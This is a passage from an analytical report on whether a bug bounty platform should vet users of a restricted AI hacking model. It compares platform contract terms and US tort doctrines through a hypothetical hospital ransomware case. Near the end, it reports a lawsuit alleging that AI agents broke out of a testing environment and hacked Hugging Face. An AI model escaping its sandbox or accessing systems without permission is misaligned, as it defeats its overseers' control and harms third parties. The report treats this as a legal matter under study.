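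- Node.js (2026), an open-source software project, received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, which was more than its security team could handle. It began requiring a minimum signal score, and in February it stopped newcomers without a score from submitting through HackerOne at all.
- The maintainer of curl, another widely used open-source tool, ended its cash rewards in January, as Sophos notes. A platform's 20% fee on nothing is nothing.
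- GitHub, whose new entry threshold came with a restructured set of rewards, now pays its best hunters much more than everyone else.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub's public rewards fell by at least half at every level. A critical flaw used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, and now earns $10,000. Hunters in the invitation-only VIP programme receive $30,000 or more and faster responses. To qualify, a hunter needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones.

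The table uses the rewards that GitHub published and adds HackerOne's standard fee. GitHub may have negotiated a different rate.

| Severity | Public reward | Fee at 20% | VIP reward | Fee at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $50 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $400 | $7,500 | $1,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 or more | $6,000 or more |

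HackerOne would earn three to four times as much from a VIP's finding as from anyone else's finding of the same severity, and a VIP's reports probably cost less to check. GitHub still wants newcomers because it expects some of them to qualify for the VIP programme later, but it has little reason to want many who never will.

These changes weaken the argument that a platform always gains from admitting more people. A hunter who submits 50 bad reports a year costs the platform money and annoys its customers. If a restricted model helped that hunter submit 500, the platform would have a strong commercial reason to withdraw access. That reason would not apply to a skilled hunter who also broke into hospitals, because the break-ins would not add bad reports to the queue.

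AI may eventually make bad reports cheap to reject. Kakavas, in *Agents vs. agents*, describes an AI agent that the software company Elastic built to check its HackerOne reports for $2 each. Elastic calibrated it against 3,300 real reports, and the agent matched human decisions 85% of the time. At that price, checking the 20 reports in the earlier example would cost $40 of the $300 fee. People would still have to deal with the agent's mistakes, but a larger crowd would become affordable again.

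Platforms can also sell services that sort the large number of incoming reports, such as H1 Validation. A platform can therefore lose money on bad reports in one part of its business and earn money from sorting them in another. Marlow would need Quarry's internal accounts to know whether the losses or the earnings were larger.

### Sales to AI developers

AI developers buy some of the same services as other customers. At the standard rate of 20%, HackerOne would earn $5,000 from a single top reward of $25,000 in Anthropic's programme for testing its weapons filter. That is about as much as it would earn in a year from 17 hunters who each make $1,500.

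HackerOne also earns money from AI red teaming, but the buyers need not be AI developers. A bank, for example, might pay to have the chatbot on its website tested. Sprague told Zorz that the number of programmes covering AI systems had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI flaws had risen 222%. These figures show growing demand for AI testing, but not how much of the money comes from companies that train models.

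In May, Bugcrowd launched a product aimed at those companies, a set of training environments for reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task, receives a score and gradually learns to do better. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026), the set contains hundreds of thousands of environments, each built from open-source software with a real flaw. The model has to find the flaw, trigger it, work out whether an attacker could exploit it, and repair it, and software scores each step.

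Bugcrowd acquired the technology behind its reinforcement learning (RL) environments when it bought Mayhem Security, an automated software testing company. Bugcrowd says providers of large language models already use the environments. It also released ExploitBench, which measures how well models develop exploits. According to SecurityBrief's *Bugcrowd launches RL environments for AI security training* (2026), this work takes Bugcrowd beyond its usual customers, corporate security teams.

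The environments use no customer data and no work from Bugcrowd's hunters, so they give Bugcrowd income that does not depend on a crowd. By selling them, Bugcrowd helps developers make models better at hacking, and it could later offer to help decide who may use those models. The two businesses are compatible, but a developer should know about both before asking Bugcrowd for an impartial opinion.

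Income from developers could make a platform stricter about which hunters it admits. Suppose a developer pays a platform $600,000 a year for red teaming, as much as 2,000 hunters would pay in fees at $300 each. Admitting one doubtful hunter for $300 would be foolish if it put that contract at risk. Other developers might also cancel after hearing of a serious case. HackerOne has a further reason to be careful because it relies on OpenAI's cyber models for some of its own products.

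The same income could also make a platform eager to approve people. A developer may want to show that it helps thousands of independent defenders, and it may earn money when they use its model. If the developer's managers judge the partnership by the number of active users, a platform that approves 2,000 hunters will look more successful than one that approves 200. The extra users would appear in the next quarterly report, but misuse might not come to light for a year, if ever.

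Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the developer can see. A platform has good reason to prevent misuse that the developer is likely to trace to a careless approval, but it has less reason to prevent misuse that nobody will trace, and may prefer not to investigate it. Under pass-through access, with the platform keeping the names, the developer would often rely on the platform to report its own mistakes.

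The sales to AI developers are documented, but any effect on a platform's motives is inferred. No public case shows a platform approving or rejecting someone to please a developer.

### What Quarry earns

HackerOne and Bugcrowd are private companies, and neither publishes its cost of checking a report or a breakdown of its income from subscriptions, reward fees, managed testing and AI developers. HackerOne publishes how much its hunters earn, and SiliconANGLE reports that Bugcrowd has raised about $180 million from investors, but neither figure is company revenue. An outsider can estimate the fee, but not the profit or how badly losing one AI developer would hurt the company.

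A developer negotiating with a platform can ask for these figures in confidence. Quarry agrees to show Marlow its accounts for last year. Subscriptions and managed testing brought in $14 million, fees on rewards $2 million, and work for two other AI developers $1.5 million. The 2,000 hunters on the list earned an average of $1,500 each, so they account for $600,000 of the fees.

Quarry therefore depends far more on its subscribers than on these hunters' fees. It could lose all 2,000 hunters and keep more than 96% of its income, provided its subscribers stayed. But Quarry's sales staff tell customers that "thousands of AI-equipped researchers" will look at their systems, and Quarry expects this to bring in new subscriptions, so the number of approved hunters matters even if most of them never find anything.

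Quarry also asks Marlow for a yearly payment for each active hunter to cover administration, which it had not requested in its first letter. Marlow refuses because Quarry would then lose money each time it suspended a hunter. Marlow is willing to discuss a fixed payment, but first it wants to know what Quarry would owe if a hunter misused the model. It asks for the terms that Quarry's customers and hunters have already accepted.

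## Reading who is responsible under the platform's terms

Quarry sends Marlow its standard terms for customers and for hunters, both of which follow HackerOne's closely. Marlow's lawyer reads them alongside the published terms of HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack to see whether they are unusual.

### Finding the right version

HackerOne spreads its terms over several documents. Its current customer terms apply to orders signed on or after May 11, 2026, so an older customer may still have an earlier version. The current terms cover hunters, warranties (promises about the quality of a service) and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses from specified claims). They no longer contain the default 20% fee on rewards, so pricing is set in each order form.

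The liability caps, which limit the total one party can owe another, are in HackerOne's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024), not in its customer terms. The general terms date from July 20, 2024, and were still online in June 2026, but a developer should check for a later revision.

Bugcrowd's main customer terms are in one document, and the current version took effect on December 11, 2025. It was at least the fourth version that year, and the previous one had been in effect for only six days. YesWeHack's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) is version 7.0, dated January 22, 2025, and YesWeHack may have issued a newer version since.

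Intigriti's *Researcher Terms & Conditions* is undated, but whichever version is online applies. It governs bug hunters, and Intigriti has a separate Master Services Agreement for customers. A developer would need to read that agreement before concluding anything about what Intigriti owes it.

The table compares the clauses that matter most when a hunter does something wrong.

| | HackerOne | Bugcrowd | Intigriti | YesWeHack |
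|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Customer terms from May 11, 2026, in force; general terms from July 20, 2024, online in June 2026 | December 11, 2025, in force | Hunter terms, undated; the online version applies | January 22, 2025; a later version is possible |
| Hunter's status | Independent third party; not an employee, contractor or agent | Independent contractor; not an employee, agent or subcontractor | Independent party; not an employee, agent or partner | Independent researcher; not an employee or subcontractor |
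| Promises about vetting | None in the customer terms; rankings are no endorsement | Only vetted hunters receive invitations to private programmes | Hunters need an identity check to receive a bounty | None; the customer selects hunters |
| Warranty | Qualified staff, professional work, and a service that matches the order form and documentation | Commercially reasonable efforts towards professional service | To hunters, none: the platform comes "as is" | Reasonable efforts to provide the service with due care |
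| Platform's indemnity to the customer | Claims that the platform infringes intellectual property | Claims that the hosted service infringes intellectual property | See the customer agreement | No general indemnity |
| Customer's indemnity to the platform | Includes claims from what hunters do at the customer's request | Claims that access to the tested systems or data was unauthorised | See the customer agreement | Mainly intellectual property claims over the customer's material |
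| Cap on what the platform owes | To a customer, 12 months of fees; to a hunter, $1,000 | 12 months of payments for the hosted service, except for confidentiality and indemnities | To hunters and third parties, €1,500 per claim and per year | 12 months of fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and some other cases |
| Remedy for a hunter's misconduct | A claim against the hunter, unless HackerOne agrees otherwise in writing | Bugcrowd accepts no responsibility for the hunter | The customer can enforce the hunter terms directly | YesWeHack accepts no liability if a hunter breaks the rules |

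### Contractors, or not even that

Under its terms, Bugcrowd treats hunters as independent contractors and states that it is not responsible for them. Under HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), a hunter is an independent third party who uses the platform to connect with customers, and is not HackerOne's contractor.

According to HackerOne, the hunter provides a service to the customer, while HackerOne introduces the two and passes on the money. Its general terms explicitly exclude hunters from its subcontractors, a group that includes firms supplying it with staff who see customers' data. HackerOne reviews its subcontractors' quality and security and binds them to contracts designed to meet its own obligations.

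Bugcrowd makes a similar distinction. It does not treat hunters as working on its behalf, and it has a separate contract for firms that do. Its *Service Provider Agreement* requires these firms to run criminal background checks on their staff, cover losses caused by their own neglect, carry insurance, and let Bugcrowd audit their records up to twice a year. Hunters have much lighter duties under the *Standard Disclosure Terms*. They must keep to a single account, test only the listed systems and protect confidential information.

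For Marlow, the label a platform gives a hunter matters less than the disclaimers that come with it, and a court might not treat the label as decisive. HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack all decline responsibility for a hunter's conduct in these documents.

### Who chose the hunter

Under HackerOne's customer terms, a reputation ranking is not an endorsement, and customers select and use hunters at their own risk. This is slightly awkward, because HackerOne's own software uses reputation scores to select whom to invite to private programmes. YesWeHack also offers rankings to help customers choose hunters, but leaves the customer responsible for the choice. If Marlow accepted a clause like this, Quarry would be recommending 2,000 hunters without promising that any of them was suitable.

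HackerOne approves hunters' registrations and can close an account at any time without notice. But it does not promise customers that it will use these powers in any particular case.

HackerOne's rules for businesses that hunt for bugs leave another gap. Under its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), a business account has one to three registered owners, who must each verify their identity every 12 months. The business can authorise other people to use the account and is fully responsible for what they do. It must list those users if HackerOne reasonably asks, but they need a background check only if a customer requires one. If Quarry's list of 2,000 approved names includes such accounts, considerably more than 2,000 people could have access to the model.

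HackerOne's business hunters also need permission before putting confidential information from the platform, such as details of a flaw, into an outside AI tool. Marlow's model would be an outside tool, so even an approved hunter might not be allowed to use it on a particular customer's findings.

HackerOne warrants that its services will match its documentation as well as the order form. Its help pages describe the identity check, so a customer could argue that HackerOne breaks this warranty if it fails to run one. HackerOne might reply that a help page about hunters is not part of the service it sells.

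Bugcrowd makes a clearer promise about selection. It divides hunters into Group A, who have passed its vetting, and Group B, the general population, and invites only Group A to private programmes. The customer terms do not describe the vetting, so a developer would have to ask what it involves.

Bugcrowd also promises commercially reasonable efforts to ensure that its services are professional and meet industry standards. It defines those services to include hunters' testing, so the promise seems to cover the same people for whom Bugcrowd says it is not responsible. If a customer's lawyer relied on that definition, Bugcrowd's lawyer would point to the disclaimer. Even on the customer's reading, one hunter's misconduct would not prove that Bugcrowd had failed to make reasonable efforts.

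If a customer can claim only against the hunter, it needs to know who the hunter is. Intigriti lets hunters use pseudonyms but reserves the right to reveal a hunter's identity when a customer or anyone else claims that the hunter caused damage. Bugcrowd treats hunters' identities as its own confidential information, and its customer terms contain no similar provision for revealing them. Because Quarry would keep the list of names under its proposal, Marlow would want a rule closer to Intigriti's.

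### A $5 million loss

Suppose Marlow signs Quarry's terms as a customer and pays Quarry $400,000 over the next year. One of Quarry's hunters then uses Marlow's model to break into a hospital. The break-in costs Marlow $5 million, made up of $600,000 for the investigation, $2.4 million to settle the hospital's claim, and $2 million in lost profit when alarmed customers leave.

Marlow can sue the hunter, but it can recover from Quarry only on a claim that Quarry's terms allow. Those terms, like HackerOne's, limit Marlow to a claim against the hunter for anything the hunter did regarding Marlow's programme or the hunter's reports. Marlow's lawyer could argue that this clause does not apply because an attack on a hospital has nothing to do with either. That argument would help little, because she would still have to show that Quarry itself had done something wrong, and another clause puts the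 selection and use of any hunter at the customer's own risk.

Her best chance is the warranty, if the order form promised that Quarry would check every hunter's identity and Quarry didn't check this one's. Under the wording of HackerOne's customer terms, Marlow would have to report that failure within 30 days of when it happened, even if nobody had noticed it. If Quarry skipped the check in January and the attack was discovered in June, Marlow would be about four months late.

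Even if Marlow complained on time, it would probably recover nothing under these terms. The only remedy for a broken warranty is that the platform performs the service again or makes commercially reasonable efforts to correct the fault. Quarry would therefore check the hunter's passport, but by then the result would mainly be useful to a police investigation.

Suppose Marlow had persuaded Quarry to remove only the deadline and the restriction on remedies. Marlow would then have a claim, but it could not recover the $2 million in lost profit. HackerOne's general terms exclude lost profits and several other kinds of damages, including consequential damages, which are roughly the losses that follow indirectly from a breach.

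Quarry would argue that the remaining $3 million is consequential too, because a skipped identity check causes no loss until a hunter commits a crime. Marlow would answer that the whole purpose of the check was to prevent such crimes, or at least to make the culprit easy to find. Marlow would have $3 million in recoverable losses if it won this argument, and would again get nothing if it lost.

The cap, which does not depend on the size of the loss, would then reduce the $3 million to $400,000, the amount Marlow had paid in the previous 12 months. Marlow would recover 8% of its total loss and bear the other $4.6 million, unless the hunter could pay.

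The cap may even be below $400,000. HackerOne collects rewards on the hunters' behalf, so reward money probably doesn't count as payment for HackerOne's own services. If $150,000 of Marlow's payments went to hunters, the cap could fall to $250,000. It could also be lower for a claim that arose two months into the contract, because very few earlier payments would count toward it.

The cap can also be far lower for a new service. HackerOne limits its liability for an early-access feature to the fees the customer paid for that feature, and its liability for a feature it labels experimental to $100. A developer that agrees to try a new access scheme under similar terms could be accepting one of these limits.

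A cap based on fees makes even less sense if the developer pays nothing. Quarry originally proposed that Marlow supply the model while Quarry earned its money from customers, so twelve months of Marlow's fees would be zero. Marlow might not even be a customer in that arrangement, in which case these terms would not apply to it and the two companies would need a new contract.

Bugcrowd's terms would be somewhat better for Marlow. They don't limit the remedy for poor service to redoing the work, and the cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality. If Bugcrowd itself leaked a restricted model's login details, and these counted as confidential information, the developer might recover more than it had paid, but it still couldn't recover lost profits or indirect losses. YesWeHack lifts its cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Admitting a hunter whom two customers had already reported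 for extortion might qualify as gross negligence, but a clerical mistake probably wouldn't. The customer has two years to claim after learning what happened.

If Quarry offered an operated service, its own staff would run the model, so it could no longer defend itself by describing whoever typed the prompt as an independent third party. HackerOne's promise to use qualified personnel would cover staff in that position. But the cap would still apply, and HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) make customers responsible for checking the output of its AI features and for anything they do with it.

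### When the customer owes the platform

The hospital might also sue Quarry. Under HackerOne's customer terms, the customer must cover the platform's losses and legal costs if a third party makes a claim over something hunters did at the customer's request.

Suppose Marlow's programme page encouraged hunters to use the model to "find flaws in the software hospitals depend on". Marlow never asked anyone to attack a hospital, but Quarry would argue that the hunter had done more or less what the page encouraged. HackerOne also requires customers to have all the necessary permissions when they ask hunters to test other people's software or infrastructure. An ordinary customer can usually meet this requirement by listing only its own systems, but an AI developer that wants hunters to use its model on a wide range of software will find it much harder.

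Suppose the hospital wins $1 million from Quarry, which also spends $200,000 on lawyers, and Quarry asks Marlow to reimburse the full $1.2 million. HackerOne's cap protects the customer as well as HackerOne and has no exception for indemnities, so Marlow could probably limit its payment to $400,000. That is also the most Marlow could recover from Quarry, so the two companies' claims might cancel out.

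Under Bugcrowd's terms, the customer covers claims that access to the target systems or their data was unauthorised, and the cap does not apply. If the hospital's system counted as a target of the programme, the customer could owe the whole $1.2 million. Even after recovering $400,000 from Bugcrowd, the customer would be $800,000 worse off, on top of its original loss.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd also indemnify customers, but only against claims that the platforms' technology infringes someone's intellectual property. Neither promises to cover the customer's costs if a hunter harms a third party.

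### Whom the $1,000 cap protects

The $1,000 cap in HackerOne's general terms limits what HackerOne has to pay hunters. If HackerOne wrongly closed an account and that cost the hunter $30,000 in bounties, the hunter could claim at most $1,000 from HackerOne. The terms set no such limit on what the hunter owes a customer, an AI developer or a hospital.

Intigriti's €1,500 cap also protects the platform. It covers claims from "any third party" as well as from hunters, though whether it would bind a hospital that never agreed to it depends on the law.

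Platform terms give hunters a great deal of responsibility. Intigriti makes them liable for damage they cause to customers and others. HackerOne makes them responsible for claims from customers and third parties that arise from using the tools it provides, including AI tools. If Quarry offered Marlow's model as a tool under terms like HackerOne's, the hunter would have agreed to be responsible for the hospital's losses. A hunter who earns $1,500 a year in bounties could not cover a $5 million loss from that income.

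### Why platforms write terms like these

The terms make more sense for ordinary bug bounties, where the customer has invited the testing and controls its scope. If a hunter testing the retailer's leaking order pages crashes them, the retailer has accepted some of that risk in return for the reports, and it is also best placed to keep backups or exclude a fragile system.

These disclaimers are also older than restricted AI models. HackerOne already disclaimed all liability for contracts between customers and hunters in its *General Terms and Conditions* (2017), so it did not write that clause to avoid responsibility for a hacking model.

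A marketplace cannot supervise everyone who uses it. Hunters decide what to test and when, usually on their own computers. Paying for a single $5 million loss would take Quarry more than eight years of fees from all 2,000 hunters on its list. If it were liable for such losses, it would have to charge customers much more or admit far fewer people, and it would probably exclude newcomers without a record first. At HackerOne and Bugcrowd, the caps also apply to customers, who can sign up without risking unlimited liability for most of their own mistakes.

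Much of this defence depends on the customer's consent and control, so it becomes weak when the platform brokers access to a model. The hospital never agreed to any testing, and it cannot exclude its fragile systems from a programme it doesn't know about. Marlow can set rules for using the model, but it cannot confine a hunter to a list of targets as the retailer can. Quarry would be choosing the hunters itself, so it would be odd for Marlow to accept that Marlow had selected them at its own risk.

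Quarry could not watch 2,000 people at work, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to guarantee that none of them will commit a crime. But it can check their identities, report complaints to Marlow and suspend people promptly. Under its standard terms, it would owe Marlow very little if it failed to do these things.

### Agreeing to something else

These terms can be changed. A written agreement between HackerOne and a customer overrides HackerOne's customer terms, and the clause that limits customers to a claim against the hunter allows for a written exception. Large buyers do negotiate. For example, Carahsoft, which supplies technology to US government agencies, has a rider to HackerOne's terms that lets an agency require different terms if HackerOne agrees in writing.

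Whether an exception to a platform's standard terms is valid depends partly on where the parties write it. Bugcrowd requires both sides to sign any change to its terms, and an order can override them only if it does so expressly and only for the programme it describes. At YesWeHack, a separate master agreement takes priority over the standard terms, but terms written into a purchase order have no effect. A developer that used the same order form for both companies could end up with an exception that is valid at Bugcrowd but not at YesWeHack.

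Promises made during the sale are even less reliable. Under HackerOne's general terms, those terms and the order form replace all earlier written and oral agreements about the service. Quarry's sales director has told Marlow by email that the company "stands behind every hunter on the list". If Marlow signed Quarry's version of this clause without copying that promise into the order form, Marlow would have trouble enforcing the promise.

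Marlow's lawyer asks Quarry to sign an agreement accepting responsibility for doing its own checks properly. Quarry replies that this is unnecessary because it would be legally responsible for serious carelessness whatever its terms say. The lawyer decides to check whether that is true before she answers.

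## Finding what the law adds to the contract

Marlow's lawyer starts with the hospital because it has signed nothing. No US court appears to have ruled on a bug bounty platform that gave someone access to an AI model, so she has to reason by analogy from cases about truck drivers, surgeons and barbecue sauce. The rules also vary by state, and another careful lawyer might disagree with some of her conclusions.

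### Why the disclaimer doesn't bind the hospital

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Quarry's disclaimer limits what Marlow and the hunters can claim from Quarry, but it doesn't stop an outsider from suing. In a US court, the same rule would probably defeat Intigriti's cap on claims from third parties. If an outsider sues Quarry, an indemnity could still leave Marlow paying for the lawsuit.

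Quarry could also use the disclaimer as evidence. Bugcrowd, for instance, states in its customer terms that it does not control or supervise hunters. A court deciding how much control a platform had would consider a statement like that, along with what the platform did in practice.

Suppose the hospital, Eastfield, is in California, and the facts are close to the worst possible for Quarry. Two customers had complained that a hunter threatened to publish their security flaws unless they paid more. Quarry closed both complaints without investigating, told Marlow that nobody on its list had a complaint on file, and gave the hunter a login. The hunter used Marlow's model to break into Eastfield, scrambled its records and demanded a ransom.

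Eastfield lost $2 million in income from cancelled operations, spent $900,000 restoring its systems, and replaced $100,000 worth of monitors that the attack ruined. A delayed scan also left one patient with permanent injuries.

### Employer's liability

Eastfield's weakest claim is that Quarry is liable for the hunter's attack as an employer would be. An employer has to pay for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Eastfield would have to prove that the hunter was Quarry's employee or agent and that the attack fell within the job. It could point out that Quarry chose the hunter, issued the login and could suspend access. But hunters choose their own targets, hours and methods, and earn no wage from Quarry. Even an employee who attacked a hospital for ransom would probably be acting outside the job.

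Companies are sometimes liable for people who only appeared to be their agents. In *Whitlow v. Rideout Memorial Hospital* (2015), an emergency doctor failed to diagnose a patient's fatal brain hemorrhage. The hospital's admissions form and signs described such doctors as independent contractors, but the California Court of Appeal let the patient's children pursue their claim that the doctor had appeared to be the hospital's agent. That claim depends on what the patient reasonably believed. Eastfield had no dealings with the hunter before the attack, so it can't have relied on any appearance.

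Worker-status laws deal with a different question, which is whether workers count as employees. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, presumes that a platform employs a worker if the facts show that it controls and directs the work, though the platform can try to prove otherwise. The directive helps people claim employment rights and regulates the software that manages them. California uses a separate test to decide who its wage laws cover.

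If Quarry's hunters qualified as employees under rules like these, Quarry might owe them paid leave, but Eastfield would still have to show that the attack was part of the hunters' work. Even if the hunters were plainly not employees, Quarry could be liable for its own carelessness, the basis of Eastfield's other claims.

### Choosing a contractor carelessly

In *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024), a farm had hired a neighbouring farm to haul its sugar beets. The neighbour's driver crossed the centre line and seriously injured another driver, Pedro Alonzo. The driver at fault had a suspended licence, several convictions for driving while impaired and an active arrest warrant, and neither farm had checked his record. The Minnesota Supreme Court confirmed that the state allows claims for carelessly selecting a contractor, as most states do.

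The court followed the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs. Under its rule, the injured person must show that the defendant did not take reasonable care to choose a competent and careful contractor, and that this failure caused physical harm. How much care is reasonable depends on the work. Someone hiring for simple, fairly safe work can usually rely on a contractor's good reputation, but highly dangerous, specialised work may require a much more thorough investigation.

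Building working attacks on software takes special skill, and a dishonest person can do great damage with them. Eastfield could therefore argue that Quarry had to do far more than check a passport, and that it certainly had to investigate two complaints of extortion.

Quarry would answer that it never hired the hunter, let alone to attack Eastfield. HackerOne could add that under its terms hunters are not even its contractors, but Bugcrowd could not easily make that argument.

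The harm must also result from whatever made the choice careless. If the only warning had been that the hunter wrote poor reports, Quarry would not be liable for a ransom attack. The extortion complaints meet this requirement unusually well.

*Alonzo* also bears on business accounts, where a platform approves a company and the company decides who uses the account. Similarly, the beet farm chose the neighbour, who chose the driver. The trial judge thought liability should stop at the choice of contractor. One appeal judge thought a jury could find that the farm should have known its neighbour hired drivers carelessly. The Minnesota Supreme Court split evenly on whether this claim should go to trial, so the farm won and the disagreement remains unresolved.

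### Hospitals and independent doctors

The closest comparison is a hospital that does not employ the doctors who operate there but decides which doctors may use its operating rooms.

In the California Court of Appeal's *Elam v. College Park Hospital* (1982), Sophia Elam sued over foot surgery by a podiatrist she had chosen herself, who had his own practice and billed her directly. Before admitting him to its staff, the hospital had verified his degree, his licence and his surgical privileges at two other hospitals. But about four and a half months before Elam's operation, it learned that another patient had sued him for malpractice.

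The court held that a hospital can be liable for carelessly screening its medical staff, even when the doctors are not its employees or agents. It reversed a ruling that had ended the case without a trial, because there was a real dispute over whether the hospital should have investigated after learning of the earlier lawsuit. Like the hospital, Quarry checked someone's credentials and then received a warning, so Eastfield could use *Elam* to argue that one initial check was not enough.

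Many other states allow similar claims. *Larson v. Wasemiller*, a 2007 Minnesota Supreme Court decision, arose from gastric bypass surgery by a doctor whom a hospital had allowed to operate. According to Whitmore's *A Survivor's Guide to Larson v. Wasemiller*, Minnesota joined 30 other states in recognising the claim, while two had refused to do so.

The comparison with Quarry fails because of who was hurt. Elam was the hospital's own patient, and California courts had already held that hospitals must take reasonable care to protect their patients. State rules also required hospitals to review their medical staff. Quoting the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital*, the court in *Elam* said patients expect that a hospital will do all it reasonably can to cure them and won't leave its staff to act solely on their own responsibility.

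Eastfield had no relationship with Quarry and expected nothing from it. The hunter attacked Eastfield's computers, not a system that Quarry operated, and Marlow's lawyer knows of no law that requires platforms to vet hunters. Elam was also harmed by an incompetent surgeon, while Eastfield was attacked by a skilled criminal. Elam is more like the retailer with the leaking order pages, which pays Quarry and lets Quarry's hunters into its systems, but the retailer has signed the disclaimer.

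One reason the California Court of Appeal gave was that hospitals were in the best position to judge the doctors they admitted, and the threat of liability would encourage them to look more carefully. This reasoning applies well to Quarry, because Marlow could not have known about the two complaints unless Quarry told it.

Some states make these claims harder to bring. Justia's *Walling v. Brenya* summarises an Ohio ruling that a claim over a hospital's decision to let a doctor practise there cannot proceed unless a court finds, or the parties agree, that the doctor was negligent. Under a similar rule, Eastfield would have to prove the hunter's wrongdoing as well as Quarry's. It might first need a court order to learn the hunter's name, which only Quarry knows.

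### Entrustment and undertakings

Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a person who lends a car to a drunk friend can be liable for the crash. Eastfield would have to show that Quarry supplied something to a person it knew, or had reason to know, was likely to use it dangerously, and that physical harm followed. The claim looks promising because Quarry gave a login to someone with two extortion complaints against them.

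However, courts developed the rule for physical objects such as cars and guns, and might not extend it to software. Quarry could also argue that only Marlow could entrust the model to anyone. If Marlow kept control over users' access, Eastfield might sue Marlow as well. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a user's access if it sees activity that violates its policies. A platform that only supplied evidence or referred applicants would have a better defence because it would not have handed anything over.

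Eastfield could also claim that Quarry undertook to protect outsiders and did so carelessly. Under the Restatement, Eastfield would have to show that Quarry agreed to perform a service for Marlow that Quarry should have recognised as necessary to protect others, and that its carelessness led to physical harm. Eastfield would also have to prove either that Quarry's carelessness increased the danger, that Quarry had taken over a duty Marlow owed to outsiders, or that the harm happened because Marlow or Eastfield relied on Quarry.

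This is probably Eastfield's best claim. Marlow skipped its own checks because Quarry had offered to vet the hunters. Eastfield wouldn't need to persuade a court that the hunter was Quarry's contractor or that a login is like a car.

Quarry would reply that it undertook only to check identities and bounty records, and that it did both. The outcome would depend heavily on what Quarry had promised Marlow. A platform that promises thorough vetting could therefore face more liability than one that promises almost nothing, which gives platforms a reason to keep their promises vague.

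### The hunter's crime and Eastfield's losses

Quarry's best general defence is that the hunter, not Quarry, attacked Eastfield. A later crime can break the legal link between someone's carelessness and the harm, but usually doesn't if the risk of that crime was what made the conduct careless.

Whether Quarry could have foreseen the attack also affects whether it owed Eastfield any duty. The California Court of Appeal treated foreseeability as the main consideration. Others included how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the injury, how heavy a burden the duty would impose, and whether insurance was available. Two complaints of extortion against the hunter make a ransom attack fairly easy to foresee. If the hunter's record had been clean, Quarry would have known only that some of its 2,000 hunters might turn out to be criminals, which probably wouldn't be enough.

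OpenAI is making a similar argument in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has also disputed the company's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Quarry would be in a worse position than the one OpenAI describes, because it had received warnings about the particular person involved.

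Eastfield must also show that the attack would probably not have succeeded without Quarry's approval. If the hunter could have done the same with a public model, Quarry's carelessness made no difference. Marlow's logs might settle this, but they could also help Eastfield build a case against Marlow.

Eastfield's losses also make a negligence claim difficult. Negligence law mainly protects people and property, and courts often reject claims for purely financial loss. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak recover income they lost when residents moved away.

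The $100,000 for the ruined monitors is clearly property damage. The $900,000 for restoring the systems is less certain, because a court might not treat scrambled data as damaged property. Eastfield could recover only the part of its $2 million in lost income that resulted from property damage. Even if Eastfield proves that Quarry was careless, it might recover only $100,000 of its $3 million loss.

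The injured patient wouldn't have this problem, since a permanent injury is plainly physical harm. The patient's claim might therefore be a greater risk to Quarry than the hospital's. But the patient would also have to prove that the attack on Eastfield's systems caused the delay and that the delay caused the injury.

### Computer-crime laws

Eastfield could also try to use California's computer-crime law, which lets some victims sue for compensation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a current attempt to use it against an AI developer. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit claims that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused its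 agents to do so. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

The hunter clearly accessed Eastfield's systems without permission. Eastfield would have trouble showing that Quarry knowingly caused this when it had only ignored warnings.

The lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on a California law, in effect since January 1, 2026, that bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would do little for Eastfield, because Quarry would blame a human. It might matter more in an operated service, where the platform's own staff use the model, if the model did something they had not asked for. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

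Congress could change these rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to hold makers and users of advanced models liable, under civil and criminal law, for misuse of the models. A platform that only recommended hunters might not count as a maker or a user, so Marlow's lawyer would want to check the exact wording of any bill.

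### False statements to the AI developer

Quarry told Marlow that nobody on the list had a complaint on file, which gives Marlow a claim for negligent misrepresentation that Eastfield lacks. To prove it in California, Marlow would have to show that Quarry made a false statement of fact without reasonable grounds for believing it and intended Marlow to rely on it, and that Marlow reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The claim can cover purely financial loss.

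The statement about complaints is specific, and anyone at Quarry could have checked it in a few minutes. The sales director's promise that Quarry "stands behind every hunter" would be much less useful, because it is closer to an opinion than a fact. Quarry would also argue that Marlow, having signed the contract, could not reasonably rely on anything Quarry had told it earlier.

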